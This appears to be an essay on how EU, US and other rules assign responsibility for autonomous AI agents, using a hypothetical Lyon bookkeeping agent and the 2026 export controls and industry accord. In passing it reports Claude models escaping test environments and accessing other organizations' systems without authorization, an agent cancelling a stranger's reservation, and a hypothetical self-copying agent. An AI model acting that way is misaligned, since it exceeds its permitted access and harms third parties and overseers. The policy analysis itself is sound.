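When a builder puts a developer's model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the builder takes on the duties for the system, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. Developers must document their models and tell builders what they need to know. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

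The requirement that someone supervise an agent comes from Article 14, not from any of the model duties, and it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. The system's provider must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign someone with the training and authority to oversee it. The amount of oversight must match the risks and the system's autonomy, so a person doesn't necessarily have to approve each step.

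The high-risk duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

### When a modification moves the duty

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after somebody else modifies it. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that July, under which a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk may become the provider of a new model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission generally presumes a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original training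 compute, and expects few current modifications to use that much.

If the original training took *C* units of compute, the threshold is *C*/3. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of *C*, which is less than 3% of the threshold. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute. A builder could turn a chat model into an agent that runs all night with access to a bank account, and the model would not count as changed under this test.

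That's reasonable for duties about what a model can do, but it means that only the rules for systems can deal with a change in autonomy. Those rules depend mostly on what the system is for. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the Omnibus amendments, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

- It puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk.
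- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow some access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

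### A small firm with an unattended agent

Suppose a four-person firm in Lyon runs Claude in a loop and sells it to small businesses as a bookkeeping agent. Every night the agent reads a customer's inbox and pays any invoice under €500 without asking anyone. If a bakery subscribes, Anthropic is the model provider, the firm is the system provider and the bakery is the deployer.

Paying invoices isn't a high-risk use, so Article 14 doesn't apply, and nobody has a duty under the AI Act to supervise the payments. If the agent pays a fake invoice, the bakery has to rely on its contract with the firm and on ordinary liability law.

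Then the bakery tells the agent to read job applications and reject the weak ones. Now the system is high-risk, and because the bakery changed its purpose, the bakery becomes the provider. It takes on design duties meant for a software company. The Lyon firm must help unless its terms ruled out high-risk uses, which gives it a good reason to add that sentence to its terms. (A separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also restricts important decisions about people that no human takes part in.)

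If the firm sold a hiring agent itself, it would need a written agreement with Anthropic about information and technical access. Anyone who gives away open-source tools other than general-purpose models is exempt from this requirement, so the maintainers of an open-source scaffold would owe the firm nothing under this rule.

The law assigns duties to whoever chose the risky use, which is fair, but that party may be the least able to carry them out. Some of the people who have caused accidents would have no duties as deployers. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation was using it for himself, so he wouldn't have counted as a deployer even if he had lived in the EU.

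California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their frontier models, including risks from internal use. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A firm like the one in Lyon would have no duties under the law if it were in California, because it trains no frontier model.

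Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also from January 2026, comes closest to governing autonomy directly. It advises organizations to limit the tools and data their agents can use and to choose when a person must approve an action. The Lyon firm and the bakery could follow it almost line by line, starting by deciding which payments need a person's approval. But the framework is voluntary, and the binding rules in Europe and California depend on how capable a model is or what a system is for, as developers' usage policies mostly do.

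### The export controls of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act through a developer. On June 2, President Trump signed an order asking for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Within a week, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

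On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from the public, perhaps because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a broad launch about 12 days later, according to a report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

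The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles aren't independent. But in June, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026): the "voluntary" program was really a system of preapproval.

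These interventions governed capability. For 19 days, the public could not use Fable 5 at all, whether in a chat with a person reading every reply or in an unattended agent. When the model came back, users could give their agents the same permissions as before. The episode is strong evidence that a government can control access to the newest closed models by dealing with one or two companies. Controlling autonomy the same way would be much harder, because officials would have to learn how thousands of customers had set up their agents.

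It wouldn't work on published weights either. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The Accord and the proposed laws

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the government asked developers to check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee receives the results and makes sure the problems get fixed.

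The monitoring covers capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Recent accidents explain this limit on how agents behave. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

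But the Accord does not cover whether a customer must supervise an agent. Its text, quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves companies free to decide how much oversight they get. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January, so that may change a little.

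Amodei wants binding rules. In the November essay, Amodei rejected a general pause in AI development and outlined a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or deployed it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
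3. Outside evaluators would get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait before helping to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Four of these are mainly about capability and how safely companies build it. The waiting period in the fourth limits one use of agents inside the companies, but it would apply even if an engineer approved every step the agent took. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. The proposed legal wait would therefore keep the agents that do AI research noticeably behind the newest models, while Anthropic's 14-day wait barely does.

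The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would mainly limit what developers may build. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would restrict a use of agents as well as a capability.

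Neither proposal will easily become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

### Private power and presidential power

If developers decide how much freedom agents get, a few unelected executives make the rules for everyone who uses an agent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Users have little recourse when a developer makes a bad decision. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting its access, and Anthropic's filters wrongly banned some accounts in January. Public trust in the companies is also low. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times'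 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

Amodei accepts much of this. The November essay warns against relying on self-regulation alone, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Amodei proposes letting the government overrule the companies.

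But if a few companies control agents, anyone who controls those companies controls agents too. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets one party's national committee use the newest models before an election and denies them to the other's. The James Madison Institute makes a similar argument from the right. A company that can't earn money from a model until officials approve it will be inclined to give them what they ask for, and a safety test could turn into a demand about what the model may say.

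There's no public proof that anything like this has happened, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so outsiders had reason to question the administration's motives. Without published rules, they had no good way to check them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, though it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

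Published criteria, court review and time limits would answer the objection fairly well for a rare decision, such as blocking one dangerous model. The Center for American Progress wants all restrictions disclosed and open to challenge in court, and perhaps a way for Congress to override them. Such safeguards would work badly for everyday supervision of agents, where a developer might refuse thousands of customers a week and no court could hear all the appeals.

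### Incumbents and competition law

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that big companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. If audits and testing cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* warns that licensing could end up protecting incumbents from competition.

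The usual remedy is a threshold. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's outline covers only frontier developers. Anthropic would also have to obey the rules it proposes, including an order to stop training. Amodei had already mentioned the accusation in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), as something Anthropic puts up with when it advocates regulation.

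Even so, Sacks has a point about the effects, whatever the motives. A speed limit that slows every company equally also helps the leader stay ahead. Holding developers responsible for every agent built on their models would favor incumbents much more than Amodei's plan does. Anthropic couldn't see how the Lyon firm's customers supervise their payments, so its safest choice would be to refuse the firm and sell the bakery an agent of its own.

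Restraint is easier with only a few developers, partly because they can coordinate, but US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, even well-meant ones. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to discuss prices until a client had picked one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it and refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

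If five developers agreed to require approval before any agent spends money, they could defend the agreement as a safety standard, and courts are usually more lenient with technical standards than with rules about price. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier, because it would directly limit what customers can buy. The signers of the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump's signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law, because only Congress can grant an exemption.

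A developer may adopt a limit on its own and hope that others follow, as Amodei hopes they will follow Anthropic. If they do not, a statute could require the same limit of everyone, which would remove both the antitrust problem and the temptation to defect. Competition law therefore counts against private agreements among developers, but not against making developers responsible by law.

### Single points of failure and resilience

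The 19 days without Fable also showed that one decision can affect many people. Anyone who had built an agent around that model had to switch to another or stop, however carefully they supervised the agent.

Relying on developers can also weaken the other checks. Suppose a developer's safeguards miss 10% of an agent's harmful actions and a deployer's approval rules miss 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of harmful actions get past both. If the deployer drops its rules because the developer is now responsible, 10% get through. The second check helps less if the two tend to miss the same actions, which seems likely when both use the same model as a reviewer.

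In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base a general case against concentration on concerns like these. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, with resilience, which makes society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They argue that nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and that it leaves society fragile because so much depends on a few companies never failing. They would rather strengthen many separate defenses.

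If the gym repairs the flaw in its booking system, for example, no agent can exploit it again, including one running on an open-weight model. A bank that holds the first payment to a new recipient for a day protects the bakery in the same way. This argument is very strong when harms add up over many small cases, because nobody needs to prevent every case and people can learn from the early ones.

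Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing for a harm that nobody can undo, such as an agent that copies itself across the internet. Resilience also takes time to build, and restrictions by developers can provide some of that time, as the limited release of Mythos Preview did. So someone could accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and still want developers to hold back a few of the newest capabilities for several months.

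### Three ways to assign responsibility

A legislature could make developers responsible for what agents do, make deployers responsible, or make each party responsible for what it can observe and control. The table compares these designs using Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper.

| Condition | Developers | Deployers | Each party for its own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for the person at fault aren't enough | True of anonymous users, false of most businesses | The design assumes the opposite | Adds duties for others where penalties fail |
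| The party lacks its own reasons to act | Often, since longer runs bring in more revenue | Depends on who bears the loss | Differs from party to party |
| The party can prevent the harm reliably | Only for the newest capabilities, and for months | For permissions and approvals, if it wants to | Better, because a harm must pass several checks |
| The party can detect it at reasonable cost | Large-scale abuse, but rarely a missing supervisor | Cheaply, since it chose the settings | Cheaply, if the parties share what they know |

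Making developers responsible works best when one careless or malicious user could turn a new capability into a disaster, which is also when a government has the most reason to worry. The developer can withhold the model, and no substitute exists yet. If an agent makes a mistaken payment at a bakery, however, the developer would be guessing about nearly all the relevant facts.

Making deployers responsible is ordinary liability rather than gatekeeping, and it would probably be enough for many businesses. The bakery would lower its payment limit or choose a vendor with better approval tools, and vendors would have to compete on safety. But a baker can't tell whether a model tends to cheat, and fines do little to deter people the authorities can't identify.

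If each party were responsible for its own part, Anthropic would watch for abuse across its accounts and tell builders how often the model makes dangerous mistakes. The Lyon firm would turn approvals on by default and keep a record of every payment. The bakery would set the limits and read what it approved, and the bank would hold unusual transfers. Article 25 already includes a duty to pass on known failure modes, but only once a system is high-risk. Extending that duty to any agent that can spend money or delete data would cover far more of the accidents that happen.

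Dividing responsibility risks letting everyone blame someone else, as Amazon and its anonymous employees did after the Kiro outage. A law could reduce this risk by making a company bear the loss if it can't produce records of the part it controlled. That would give the Lyon firm a reason to log approvals and the bakery a reason to keep a record of its settings.

A shared system also seems to handle deliberate misuse best of the three, though it leaves large gaps. If an anonymous person runs an open-weight model at home, no developer is monitoring the account and officials can't find the deployer. The bank and the website can still refuse the agent, but only if they notice it.
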